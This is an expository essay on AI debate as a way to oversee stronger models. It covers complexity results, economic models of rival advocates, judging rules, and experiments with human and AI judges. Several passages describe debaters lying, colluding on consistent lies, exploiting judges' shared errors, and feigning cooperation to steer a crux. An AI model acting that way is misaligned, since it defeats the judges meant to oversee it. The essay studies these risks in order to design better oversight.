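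Irving and colleagues imagine someone asking where to go on holiday. Agent A suggests Alaska, and agent B suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. A objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and B replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after A's objection would have chosen Alaska for a bad reason, so the debate should continue until one agent has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. If A had switched to Hawaii instead of attacking Bali, A should have lost, because Bali was already a sufficient answer to Alaska. A debate therefore stays short by following one line of objections and leaving out everything else that bears on the choice.

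The opponent's incentives are supposed to make honesty the better strategy. If A makes a false claim, B gains by showing the judge its weak point, whereas A can answer any objection B raises to a true claim. This argument depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as something to test in each setting.

Neither agent has to lie, because each chooses what to argue for, unlike a defence lawyer. Irving and colleagues hope that after training both agents will give the right answer and compete to defend it best. An agent may also say that the question cannot be answered, but it then has to defend that position against an opponent that gains by showing otherwise.

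### Checking one leaf of a tree

Irving and colleagues use computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, to show how much a weak judge might achieve this way. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, and they give the debaters unlimited computing power.

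Suppose the refund program from the earlier examples has three settings and must handle four kinds of order. Someone asks whether the program gets any order wrong under setting 1. A single agent can prove that it does by naming one such order, and the judge can check this by running the program on it. Problems where a "yes" has a proof that can be checked in polynomial time make up the class NP.

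Now suppose the question is whether any setting makes the program get every order right. Naming setting 2 does not prove that one does, because the judge would still have to run all the orders, and a real program might face billions. With two agents, A names a setting, B names an order, and the judge runs the program once. The possible debates form a tree with three branches, one for each setting, and each branch splits into four leaves, one for each order. If setting 2 works for all four orders, A can name it and B has no winning reply. If every setting fails on some order, B can win whichever setting A names. As long as both agents play as well as possible, the judge can answer a question about all twelve leaves by checking only the one they reach.

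In symbols, A wins with best play if

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1,

where q is the question, x is A's statement, y is B's reply, and H is the judge's verdict, with 1 meaning "yes". Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and, researchers believe, a great deal more.

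Longer debates can also check totals. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. Suppose A claims there are seven primes between 1 and 16, when there are actually six. A must then say how many are in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to seven, so at least one is wrong. B picks a half with a wrong count, and A must split that half in turn.

| Range in dispute | A's claim | True number of primes |
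|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge checks A's additions and then only has to notice that 15 is 3 × 5. Doubling the range adds one split, so a dispute about the first million numbers takes 20 splits. If A had told the truth at the start, B could only have challenged true counts and would have lost when the judge checked the last one.

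### How little the judge has to read

The judge does not have to read the whole debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) work out the smallest number of bits, or yes-or-no symbols, that a judge must read to reach the right verdict. In one of their methods, cross-examination, A writes out the result of every step in a computation, and B either accepts them all or points to one step where the result does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads only that step.

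For a computation of s steps, each combining two bits into one, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits. With about a million steps, that is about 23 bits, of which 20 show where B is pointing, two are the inputs to that step and one is its result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if a polynomial-length debate can settle a problem before a polynomial-time judge, a debate can also settle it with the judge reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length. They also prove that if every one of the input's n bits can affect the answer, the judge must read at least about log₂ n bits, because k reads, each chosen using the earlier results, can reach at most about 2ᵏ different places.

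This saves the judge's time, but not the debaters'. A still has to write out a million steps, and B has to find the bad one. The judge must also be able to recognise a bad step, which is trivial when the step combines two bits but much harder when it is a claim about passport services.

### What optimal play assumes

The proofs assume that both debaters play perfectly, which no trained model will do. Li, Xun and colleagues note in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) that the 2018 result holds for debaters with unlimited computing power. When both have limited computing power, a dishonest debater may be able to make an argument with an error that its opponent cannot find. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem.

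Irving and colleagues raised several other doubts about their own proposal. The debaters need to be about equally strong, because a much stronger one could tell lies that the other cannot refute. Using the same trained model on both sides mostly solves this. Training could also cycle. Once both agents are honest, they no longer encounter lies and may forget how to expose them, so one of them could win for a while by lying again. It is also unclear how agents behave when their play is nearly perfect. Irving and colleagues hope that such agents would miss some arguments but not try to mislead, and admit that this is "far from a solid argument".

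The judge can fail too. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and a debate about advanced mathematics may end in a sentence full of terms the judge doesn't know. Some facts must be open to inspection, since two agents cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody can ever see it. The rule that B wins by refuting any one of A's points makes sense when A's conclusion needs every point to hold, but not when A has ten weak clues that are convincing together. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak clue only if the debater overstated it.

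Rewarding only a win may also encourage reckless lies. Suppose the judge scores A's performance from −1 to 1, B gets the opposite score, and the higher score wins. A is slightly behind and will finish on −0.2 if it stays honest. A bold lie has a 20% chance of raising A's score to 0.2, but otherwise B will expose it and A will finish on −0.8. If only winning counts, A should lie, because honesty is sure to lose. If each agent's reward is its score, A should stay honest, because lying brings an average of −0.6. Irving and colleagues propose rewarding scores in this way to discourage such lies, though it requires more from the judge than picking a winner.

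Irving and colleagues could approximate perfect play only in a small game. The judge was an image-recognition program that saw six pixels from a picture of a handwritten digit. Two debaters saw the whole picture. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing inked pixels, whose position and shade they could not falsify. With six inked pixels chosen at random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, it sided with the honest debater 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Before each move, a search program tried out thousands of continuations against the judge, so these results show what very strong play can achieve, not what agents would learn through training.

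The rules of the game affected how often the honest debater won. The liar had to name its false digit at the start. Without this requirement, and with any wrong guess by the judge counting as a win for the liar, the honest debater's success rate with six pixels fell from 88.9% to 74.4%. Most of the lies that still worked involved the digits 8 and 9, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues suspect that this happened because the debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so an honest debater could not disprove an 8 by pointing to a blank spot where an 8 has ink.

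### Partisans who can hide evidence

Economists were studying rival advocates decades earlier, usually in models where an advocate can hide evidence but not fake it. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that competition between advocates can bring out everything a decision-maker needs to know, depending on the decision-maker and on how far the advocates' interests conflict.

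Suppose a contractor wants a shop to approve its refund code. It ran ten tests, three of which failed, and shows the shop only the seven passes. If the shop knows there were ten tests and understands what the contractor wants, it will assume the missing three failed. Hiding them then gains the contractor nothing, and the shop doesn't need a rival to reveal them. If the shop doesn't know how many tests there were, or takes what it sees at face value, it will approve the code. Opposed interests matter more here than the number of advocates. A second party that also profits from approval will hide the same three failures, but a rival that has seen the results and profits from rejection will show them, so the shop needs neither suspicion nor prior knowledge.

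### Partisans who must search for evidence

In Milgrom and Roberts' model, the parties already have their evidence, but in other cases someone may have to be paid to look for it. That could be a neutral investigator, but governments often set up ministries with conflicting missions instead. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, asked why they don't tell each ministry to pursue the general good, and suggested that advocates of particular interests produce better information about a policy's pros and cons. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) turned this into a formal argument, which *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates and extends.

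A contract can easily depend on the final decision, but not on how hard someone searched or how good the evidence was. Suppose a shop may lengthen its refund period, shorten it or leave it unchanged. There may be a good reason to lengthen it and a good reason to shorten it. If both or neither turn up, the shop leaves the period unchanged. Searching for either reason takes an investigator 1 unit of effort and succeeds 40% of the time, independently of the other search.

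A single investigator paid for any change in the period has little reason to search on both sides. Searching on one side leads to a change 40% of the time, while searching on both leads to a change only when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of the time. The second search costs 1 and raises the chance of being paid by 8 percentage points, so the payment must be at least 1/0.08 = 12.5 to make the second search worthwhile. On average the shop then pays 0.48 × 12.5 = 6 for work that costs 2. Paying for no change would be even worse, because the investigator could collect the payment by doing nothing.

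With two partisans, the shop pays one only if the shop lengthens the period and the other only if the shop shortens it. Each gets its way when its own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time. A payment of 1/0.24, or about 4.17, covers each one's effort on average, and the shop pays an average of 2 in total, instead of 6 with a single investigator. If a search succeeded half the time or more, no payment based on the decision would get a single investigator to search both sides, but such payments would still work with two partisans.

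The same problem can arise in AI systems. An AI reviewer rewarded only for changing a verdict does best to stop looking once it has found an argument for change, since finding an argument against it could only reduce its chance of being rewarded.

Beniers and colleagues add time to the model. If one partisan finds its evidence early and the other knows this, the second can at best bring the decision back to no change. It will keep searching only if the shop also pays it when nothing changes, but then it may be paid without doing any work. They propose having the partisans search one after the other and setting the second one's payment according to what the first has found. In the example, if the first partisan has found a reason to lengthen the period, the shop offers the second 1/0.4 = 2.5 if the period stays as it is. Neither partisan is then paid more on average than its effort costs,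 but the decision takes longer or the search is less thorough.

Opposition can also weaken the incentive to search. In *A Demand-Side Driven Explanation of Niche Lobbying*, Lefebvre and Martimort (2026) model interest groups that privately choose how much to investigate and may hide what they find. If only one group is expected to investigate an issue and it reports nothing, the decision-maker suspects that it found something unfavourable, so the group has a strong reason to find evidence it can show. If two opposed groups investigate the same issue, silence might mean that either one is hiding something, so the decision-maker reacts less to it and both groups investigate less. In this model, the decision-maker gets more information when the groups specialise in different issues.

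In Lefebvre and Martimort's model, each group's reward depends on how far the decision moves, whereas the shop can set its payments to make each search worthwhile. A designer of AI debates who chooses the rewards is closer to the shop. But the debaters in Irving and colleagues' game give up nothing by searching, though they would if a designer limited their computing time.

### Thirty-two cases against eight

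Even when both sides present honest evidence, a judge still has to reach a verdict. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) describes a politician who wants to know whether minimum wage increases have usually gone with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 past increases, 32 support one answer and 8 support the other, but the politician doesn't know which answer has the 32 and has no time to examine all 40.

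Two economists know every case and argue for opposite conclusions. A politician asks each for four supporting cases and checks all eight. An economist who submits a case that doesn't support their side loses at once. Both can easily find four supporting cases, so the politician seems at first to have learned nothing.

The economist with 32 cases, however, has many more ways to choose four. There are 35,960 sets of four among 32 cases, and only 70 among 8. Before the debate, the politician publishes a random ranking of all possible sets and promises to side with whoever submits the higher-ranked one. Each economist does best to submit the highest-ranked set it has. The best of all the sets available to the two of them is equally likely to be any of 35,960 + 70, so it belongs to the weaker side with probability

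70 / (35,960 + 70) ≈ 0.2%.

The ranking can be irrelevant to wages. Heckett and Conitzer mention a rule that favours cases from countries with seven-letter names, which works because the economist with more cases is more likely to have some from those countries.

Asking for several cases at once keeps the error small, because the number of possible sets grows much faster for the side with more cases.

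| Cases each must name | Sets open to the weaker side | Sets open to the stronger side | Chance the weaker side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 32 | 20% |
| 2 | 28 | 496 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 56 | 4,960 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 70 | 35,960 | 0.2% |

Asking for nine cases would settle the question for certain, since the weaker side has only eight. But the politician would have to check more cases and would need to know that eight was the limit.

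Good play matters as much here as in Irving and colleagues' game. If the stronger economist looked through only 70 of its 35,960 sets and submitted the best of those, it would lose half the time. The rule also measures only how many cases each side has. That answers the politician's question, which is about the balance of cases, but the rule would be a poor guide if one side had eight careful studies and the other had 32 bad ones.

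### How small the error can get

When each economist also knows which cases the other has, Heckett and Conitzer can reduce the error further. For each economist, the politician "highlights" each possible set at random with a probability of about 0.45%, and publishes the result. A highlighted set beats one that is not highlighted. For every pair of highlighted sets, one for each economist, the politician tosses a coin in advance to decide which would win. If neither economist submits a highlighted set, the politician tosses a coin at the end.

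On average, the stronger economist has about 162 highlighted sets and the weaker one has 0.3. Usually the weaker economist has none and loses to any highlighted set. If it has one, each of the stronger economist's sets beats it with probability 1/2, so the chance that all 162 fail is negligible. If it has three, the stronger economist needs a set that beats all three. Each of its sets does so with probability 1/8, so at least one of the 162 almost certainly will. The politician picks the right side at least 99.99% of the time. But the stronger economist has to know which sets it must beat, whereas under the ranking rule it can ignore its opponent.

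Heckett and Conitzer prove general bounds for both situations. Suppose the side that should win always has at least m possible moves and the other side has at most n. With a random ranking, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most n/(m + n), whether or not the debaters know each other's moves. Highlighting requires the debaters to know each other's moves, and the chance of a wrong verdict then falls faster than any inverse power of m/n as m/n grows.

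When the debaters don't know each other's moves, no rule can do much better than the ranking in every case. Heckett and Conitzer construct a debate in which the stronger side has all m moves and the weaker side has a random n of them. The weaker side can choose its move as if it had all m, using a strategy that would win half the time on average if it did. The chosen move is available with probability n/m, so the weaker side can win at least n/(2m) of the time under any rule. The ranking's bound on how often the weaker side wins is always less than twice that.

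These rules are nearly perfect when one side has far more moves, but a designer might want one that is never wrong. Heckett and Conitzer show that deciding whether such a rule exists is NP-complete. A proposed rule's error can be computed in polynomial time, but deciding whether an error-free rule exists is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem.

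Heckett and Conitzer's proof starts from a well-known NP-complete problem, deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. The formula consists of several clauses that must all hold. They turn it into a debate with one situation for each variable, which the first debater should win, and one for each clause, which the second should win. The first debater wins all its situations only if the rule favours one value for each variable, and the second also wins all its own only if those values make every clause true. A rule that is never wrong therefore exists exactly when the formula can be made true, so a quick way to tell whether such a rule exists would also be a quick way to tell whether the formula can be made true.

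This result concerns perfection in every possible debate, so it does not show that the politician's task is hard. A more practical obstacle is the number of possible moves a rule must cover. If the economists can draw their cases from 200 historical periods, the politician's rule has to cover about 65 million possible sets for each economist, and debates in ordinary language have far more possible moves. Heckett and Conitzer leave open how to describe rules for such debates compactly and whether debaters would respond well to them. They also assume that the judge can commit to any rule in advance, but a human judge may not be able to keep to it when reading a persuasive argument.

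### When both debaters can lose

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) acknowledges that few problems are zero-sum games by default, so the designer usually has to set rewards that put the agents in opposition. Irving and colleagues considered softening this opposition by rewarding both agents whenever both seem honest. They rejected the idea because nobody has a definition of honesty that the judge could apply, so the agents could agree on a consistent set of lies and both collect the reward.

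Penalizing both agents for a confusing debate can do similar damage, even without any agreement between them. Suppose each agent has noticed a real flaw in the other's answer, and both flaws are hard to explain. If neither agent mentions a flaw, the judge picks each with probability 1/2. If only one does, the judge is confused 20% of the time, and when it isn't confused, it sides with that agent 60% of the time. If both do, the judge is confused 40% of the time and otherwise picks either with equal probability. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0. The table compares a rule that treats confusion as a draw, worth 1/2 to each agent, with a rule under which both lose.

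| What the agents do | Confusion is a draw: A, B | Confusion means both lose: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Only A points out the flaw | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.48, 0.32 |
| Only B points out the flaw | 0.42, 0.58 | 0.32, 0.48 |
| Both point out a flaw | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.30, 0.30 |

When confusion counts as a draw, each agent does better by speaking up, whatever the other does. A gets 0.58 instead of 0.50 if B is silent, and 0.50 instead of 0.42 if B speaks. When confusion counts as a loss for both, each does better by keeping quiet. A gets 0.50 instead of 0.48 if B is silent, and 0.32 instead of 0.30 if B speaks. The judge then hears about neither flaw. The two rewards always add up to 1 under the draw rule, but under the other rule the total shrinks whenever an agent raises a difficult point, so the agents have a common interest in avoiding them.

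The penalty silences only some objections. With the same 20% risk of confusion, an agent whose opponent is silent would still speak up if a judge who understood the objection sided with the agent more than 62.5% of the time. But the penalty discourages agents from raising the flaws that are hardest to explain, which a judge is least likely to notice alone. It might still suit a discussion meant to help people think, where clarity matters more than catching every error.

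A fixed total is not enough either. Suppose confusion counted as a win for the agent that had not raised the objection. The rewards would still add up to 1, but an agent that spoke up alone would expect only 0.48, so both would again stay silent. A designer has to make sure that one agent's gain is the other's loss and that exposing a real flaw is likely to bring a gain.

*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) examines debaters whose interests overlap slightly because each also cares a little whether the person judging the debate ends up with the right answer. The debaters know the truth and state their answers in turn. If they agree, the person accepts their answer and credits one of them at random. If they disagree, each presents evidence for its own answer, and the person chooses.

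With two debaters and two possible answers, the outcome depends on which answer is easier to argue for. Suppose the true answer is easier. If the first debater gives the false answer, the second contradicts it and wins. If the first gives the true answer, the second does best to repeat it for an even chance of winning. Both therefore give the true answer. If the false answer is easier to argue for, the same reasoning leads both to give it, even if both would slightly prefer the person to be right, because winning the debate matters more to them.

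With three debaters, their slight preference about whether the person answers correctly decides the outcome. In Sornwanee's model, two debaters on one side out-argue one on the other, so if the first two disagree, the third chooses the winner. The third wins whichever side it joins, so it follows its slight preference. The other two anticipate this, so all three give the false answer if they all slightly prefer the person to be wrong, even when the truth is easier to argue for, and all three tell the truth if they slightly prefer the person to be right, even when it is harder to argue for. A designer who adds a third debater as a safeguard may therefore make the result depend on preferences that nobody can observe.

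Opposed rewards in training may also fail to produce opposed aims. Suppose that each time an agent won in training, the judge pressed that agent's button and a computer then recorded a point for it. One agent might come to aim for button presses and the other for points. Their aims would conflict in every ordinary debate, but both could gain if they persuaded the judge to press the first agent's button while the computer gave the point to the second. Two copies of one model are less likely to differ in this way, which is another reason to use the same model on both sides. Even agents with exactly opposed aims can welcome the same outcome if they disagree about the facts, as two people can both be glad to make a bet. Copies that have seen the same evidence should rarely disagree that much, but making them more alike may also make it easier for them to collude.

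## Arguing to win or looking for the point of disagreement

Irving and colleagues worried that judges would favour arguments for conclusions they already believe. Researchers usually test whether debate can correct a judge's false beliefs by comparing it with consultancy, in which a single agent argues to the judge for an assigned answer.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes two early results that conflicted. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not see. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found smaller gains when judges could see everything relevant in tasks such as mathematics and coding.

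### Readers who start with a false belief

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, measured judges' beliefs before and after the debate. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about and wrote ten questions on each. One development was supersonic aircraft, where the false general belief is that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. One of the questions was about US policy in the 1970s. The true answer was that the country banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. People with the false general belief tend to pick the false answer, that the country paid for exploratory research and then decided such flights were not viable.

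Each participant stated a general belief, chose between the two specific answers, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words and no information about what the participant believed. In the consultancy version, a single copy defended one of the two answers, which could be true or false, and the participant could question it. The experiment had five versions and 507 participants, roughly half of whom started with the right general belief.

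| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58, 68 | 57, 73 |

Consultancy, in which a lone advocate argues for one answer, changed more minds than debate did and raised people's confidence more, but the changes were for the worse about as often as for the better. A reader who trusts the advocate ends up right only if the advocate happens to have the true answer.

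Of the 23 people who switched answers after a debate, 19 moved to the right answer and 4 to the wrong one. If both directions had been equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time. Carro and colleagues ran many tests, which makes a chance finding more likely, but their corrected p-value of 0.028 is still below the usual threshold of 0.05. Because 54 of the 92 people in the debate group started out wrong, the group would have improved somewhat even if some people had guessed again, but guessing would have sent only about 13 or 14 of the 23 switchers to the right answer.

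The sample is too small to show how good the judges became. The final figure of 57.6% for debate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so people who read a debate may do no better than a coin toss. The figure is also not clearly higher than the 48.8% for consultancy. Comparing how far each group moved gives stronger evidence for debate. The difference is 19 points, with a margin of error of about 17 before any correction for multiple tests.

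Two other groups read debates in the same way before discussing them. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among the 127 people in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% among the 105 in the other, though neither gain was significant after correction. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, so ten points is probably a better estimate of the effect than 16.

In the original group, debate raised accuracy most among people with the false general belief, from 20.0% to 44.4%, compared with a rise from 61.7% to 70.2% among the others. More than half of those with the false belief still chose the false answer after debate.

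### Related questions and combined votes

A corrected belief should also help people answer questions that nobody has debated. Carro and colleagues had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer another on the same topic. For instance, after reading about US policy in the 1970s, a participant might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Participants were right 50.6% of the time on the first question before the debate and 58.4% of the time on the second after it, which is not significantly better than chance.

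Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit transfers, because 58.4% is almost the same as the 57.6% scored by people who answered the debated question. But the true difference between the two groups could plausibly be as large as 13 to 15 points in either direction, so the result is compatible with both full transfer and no transfer.

Judges' confidence after a debate was a useful guide to whether they were right. Of the judgments that Carro and colleagues analysed, 61% were right, but among those with a confidence of at least 75, 74% were. This suggests weighting judges' votes by their confidence. If two judges choose the wrong answer with confidence 40 and 30, and a third chooses the right one with confidence 90, the right answer wins by 90 to 70.

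After their experiment, Carro and colleagues sorted participants from its other versions into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and combined their votes. The members of each group never met. A simple majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains have a corrected p-value of 0.028, but after the debate the weighted vote was right in only two more groups than the simple majority, 47 against 45. Because the votes reuse existing answers, they do not independently confirm that debate works.

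Unlike voting, discussing a debate in small groups did not help participants. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

### AI judges with assigned beliefs

Carro and colleagues also showed the debates to AI models, most of which could already answer most of the questions correctly. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Three other commercial models showed no significant change.

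The researchers created judges that started out wrong by instructing models to hold the false general belief. Debate had little effect on Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. Consultancy raised its accuracy from 11% to 21% when the assigned belief was false but lowered it from 92% to 75% when that belief was true, as one would expect of a judge that defers to whoever is speaking. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief from 3.5% to 20.2%.

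The instructions told the model to answer from its assigned point of view, but to revise it if given strong enough reasons. A model that keeps giving the false answer may have missed the force of the argument, or it may be following the instruction to keep its assigned view. This makes an assigned belief not much like a person's mistake, a problem Carro and colleagues acknowledge. The results for models without assigned beliefs are easier to interpret. They show that a debate can make a judge worse at questions it could have answered alone.

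### Juries whose members share an error

A designer might appoint several judges if one is unreliable. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) warn that a dishonest debater can win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, and suggest that a diverse jury might make this harder.

The jury has to be diverse because voting can amplify a weakness that the judges share. Suppose a debater finds that invented statistics fool each judge 70% of the time, independently of the others. When the debater uses them, one judge is right 30% of the time, a majority of three 22%, and a majority of seven 13%.

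Carro and colleagues tested panels of three and seven AI judges, again with assigned beliefs. The judges read a debate, answered, discussed it and answered again. In panels made up entirely of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges who were right gave way more often than outnumbered judges who were wrong, even though the judges who were right were more confident. Panels that mixed models and personas showed the opposite pattern.

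| Panel | Outnumbered judges who gave up a right answer | Outnumbered judges who gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of uniform ones fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The difference between mixed and uniform panels was statistically significant with seven judges (p < 0.001) but not with three (p = 0.21). The mixed panels varied both the models and the personas, so the experiment cannot show which of the two helped. Requiring the judges to agree reduced accuracy from 92.6% to 81.9% among three-judge panels in which most members held the true belief.

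Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *On Bias Amplifications and Resistance in Multi-Agent Based LLM-as-Judge* that debate among AI judges can amplify biases such as favouring longer answers. *RoPoLL* shows that a single corrupted judge can shift a simple average of scores by any amount, and proposes a way of combining scores that tolerates corruption of up to half the judges. This method does not protect against an error that most of the judges share.

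### Agents that may concede

Debaters with fixed positions must keep arguing even after one sees that the other is right. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets them concede instead. In each round, both agents look for the crux, the specific premise or step their disagreement depends on. Each then reconsiders its answer in light of the crux and either keeps it or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and a weaker model reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

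Suppose A says the refund code has a bug and B says it doesn't. They may find that they agree about everything except whether a customer can return an item bought with a gift card. If the shop allows such returns, the code needs to handle them and A is right; otherwise B is right. The judge then only has to look up the shop's policy on gift cards, rather than understand the whole program.

Jiang and colleagues took hard multiple-choice questions, many at graduate level, and kept 620 on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. They averaged the results across two pairs of strong models and two weak judges.

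| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Judge reads separate arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| Search for the crux | 62.1% |
| Initial answer of the stronger model in each pair | 64.6% |

One of the two answers was always right, so guessing at random would have scored 50%. With the debates, the judges scored no higher than that. The search for the crux did better in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judges and question sets.

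The weak judges may not have become better at judging. The agents reached agreement on at least 96% of questions, and the judge GPT-4o-mini accepted their agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often the strong models persuaded each other of the correct answer. A designer who knew which model was stronger could have done slightly better by using that model's answers without the exchange.

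Jiang and colleagues also recorded how often each model kept or changed its answer during the exchange. Readers can use these figures to calculate how readily each model gave up right and wrong answers in a given round.

| Model | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

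GPT-4o conceded almost every time, whether it was right or wrong, much like the conforming copies in Hao and colleagues' experiments. Kimi K2 was much more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one. This helps explain why the crux method beat debate by 21 points with GLM and Kimi but by only four with GPT-4o and Claude. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o and Claude agreed on the wrong answer more often than the right one, and the judges scored about 38%, compared with about 57% when they read the two models' separate arguments.

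### Whether competition empties messages of information

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to prefer cooperation. It treats competitive debate as what economists call cheap talk, in which sending a message does not itself change the sender's payoff.

Suppose A always gains from the verdict "bug", and the judge cannot check anything A writes. A will then send whichever message works best on this judge, whether or not the change is faulty, and B will do the same for "no bug". The messages then carry no information about the code. If R(X) is the lowest error rate a judge can achieve from information X, then

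R(X₀, M) = R(X₀),

where X₀ stands for the agents' first answers and reasons and M for the messages they send in the debate. The judge might as well ignore the debate.

Chen and colleagues propose an alternative, Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate (ColMAD), which instructs agents to supply evidence the other has missed, accept its correct points, and look for weaknesses in their own claims. In the mathematical version, each agent's reward is the amount of information its message adds about the right answer. If the messages add any information, the judge's error rate can fall below R(X₀).

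The conclusion about competition depends on the judge being unable to check the messages. If A says an order produces a wrong refund and the judge can run that order, A's message is informative even though A cares only about winning. Milgrom and Roberts' advocates are similarly useful because they cannot fake evidence. Chen and colleagues accept that competitive debate has informed judges in some experiments, and claim only that opposed rewards do not guarantee this.

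The comparison also favours cooperation because Chen and colleagues rate competition by its worst equilibrium for the judge and cooperation by its best. They also assume that cooperating agents want to inform the judge, but a designer has to bring that about. Rewarding agents for the information they add would require knowing the right answers, at least during training. In the experiments, the agents are only instructed to cooperate.

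In those experiments, pairs of models looked for mistakes in answers written by GPT-4, and one model in each pair also served as the judge. Chen and colleagues' main score, F2, combines the share of mistakes the judge catches with the share of its reported mistakes that are real, and gives more weight to the first. With GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B as the pair, ColMAD averaged 83.5 over ten runs and competitive debate averaged 62.1. Du and colleagues' protocol, in which the agents read each other's answers, scored 82.1, and the better of the two models, working alone, scored 81.0.

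Cooperation thus added little to what one model could do, and most of the gap between cooperative and competitive debate comes from how badly competitive debate did. The scoring may partly explain this, because it rewards judges that flag many answers. If half the answers contained a mistake, a judge that flagged every answer would score 83. A debater who always argues that there is no mistake makes the judge more hesitant to flag one. But ColMAD still led by 76 to 60 on F1, which weights false alarms and missed mistakes equally, in a single run with the same two models. The competitive debaters also invented evidence and overstated their certainty, as the theory would predict.

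### An opponent that pretends to cooperate

An instruction to cooperate doesn't change what an agent gains from the verdict. Suppose A still earns its reward only when the judge decides "bug". To seem fair, it can concede a few small points and report moderate confidence. It can also propose a crux that suits it. If the code handles gift cards properly but has no test for foreign currencies, A can steer the discussion to the missing test and treat it as decisive.

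Only one of ColMAD's safeguards works without the agents' cooperation. A program checks whether each quotation matches the source exactly, which catches invented quotations but not accurate ones that leave out a relevant next line. The instruction to look for weaknesses in one's own claims works only if the agent actually tries to find them.

Pretended cooperation could do even more damage in Jiang and colleagues' protocol, because the judge accepts nearly every agreed answer. A dishonest agent has to convince only its partner, and a partner like GPT-4o, which gave up right answers 86% of the time, would offer little protection. Jiang and colleagues say that they assume generally honest agents, and that dishonest ones would make their method and debate similarly vulnerable. But in a debate, B gains by exposing A's false crux, however friendly A appears, provided that the judge can follow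 the objection. The drawback is that B also gains by attacking A when A is right.

Looking for the crux, the point on which a disagreement depends, suits agents that make honest mistakes, while opposed rewards are meant for agents whose aims the designer cannot trust. A designer might get some of the benefit of both by letting opposed agents narrow their dispute to a crux, then having the judge check it instead of accepting whatever the agents agree on. Researchers could test this by secretly rewarding one agent for a particular verdict and measuring how often the judge is misled.

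### Why the experiments disagree

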